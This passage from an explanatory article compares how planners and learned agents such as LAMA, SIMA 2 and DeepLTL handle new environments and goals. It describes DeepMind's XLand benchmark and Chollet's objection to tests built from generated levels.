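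"Accepts" also means different things in the third column. LAMA and CadiaPlayer receive an environment as text, and a program can check whether the text is legal before they start. SIMA 2 receives pictures, which don't indicate whether it can handle a world, so only tests can show which environments belong to its range. DeepLTL falls in between, because its goals are exact formulas but it learns about its environment only from training experience. Richens and colleagues suggest applying their extraction method to agents like DeepLTL and using the recovered model to debug them.

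DeepLTL and LAMA also require work at different times. DeepLTL may take less work for someone with one building and thousands of errands, since the same training serves all of them. LAMA would be better for someone with a thousand buildings and one errand in each, provided that the descriptions already exist. If they don't, writing them may take more work than the search, and the third column doesn't include that work.

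### A test that varies both

DeepMind introduced XLand in 2021 to vary goals and environments together. A program generates both the 3D worlds, which differ in terrain and objects, and the games played in them. Each player sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal, which combines conditions such as "near the purple sphere" using "and", "or" and "not". A player earns reward for every step at which its goal is met. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds and tested them on games outside the training set, some written by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek.

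XLand's goal language is narrower than the number of games suggests. Goals are Boolean formulas about the present state, so they can't directly express the robot's errand, which requires visits in a particular order. The worlds in the first version also share the same physics. A second version, from 2023, added rules that differ between games, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch, and an agent may have to discover these rules by trying things out. This brings it closer to ARC-AGI-3, although XLand still gives the agent its goal.

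A single average over all games can be the same for an agent that fails in every unfamiliar world and an agent that fails at every unfamiliar goal. Testers could tell these agents apart by trying both familiar and unfamiliar goals in both familiar and unfamiliar worlds. Testing unfamiliar goals in unfamiliar worlds matters because an agent may handle either change alone but fail when both come together.

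Chollet had already objected to tests with generated levels. If developers can run the generator, they can produce as many practice levels as they like, and each test level is another sample from a source they know. In his terms, such a test measures local generalization, however many levels it has. The hand-written games partly answer this objection because the generator didn't produce them, but the people who wrote them also knew the training worlds.
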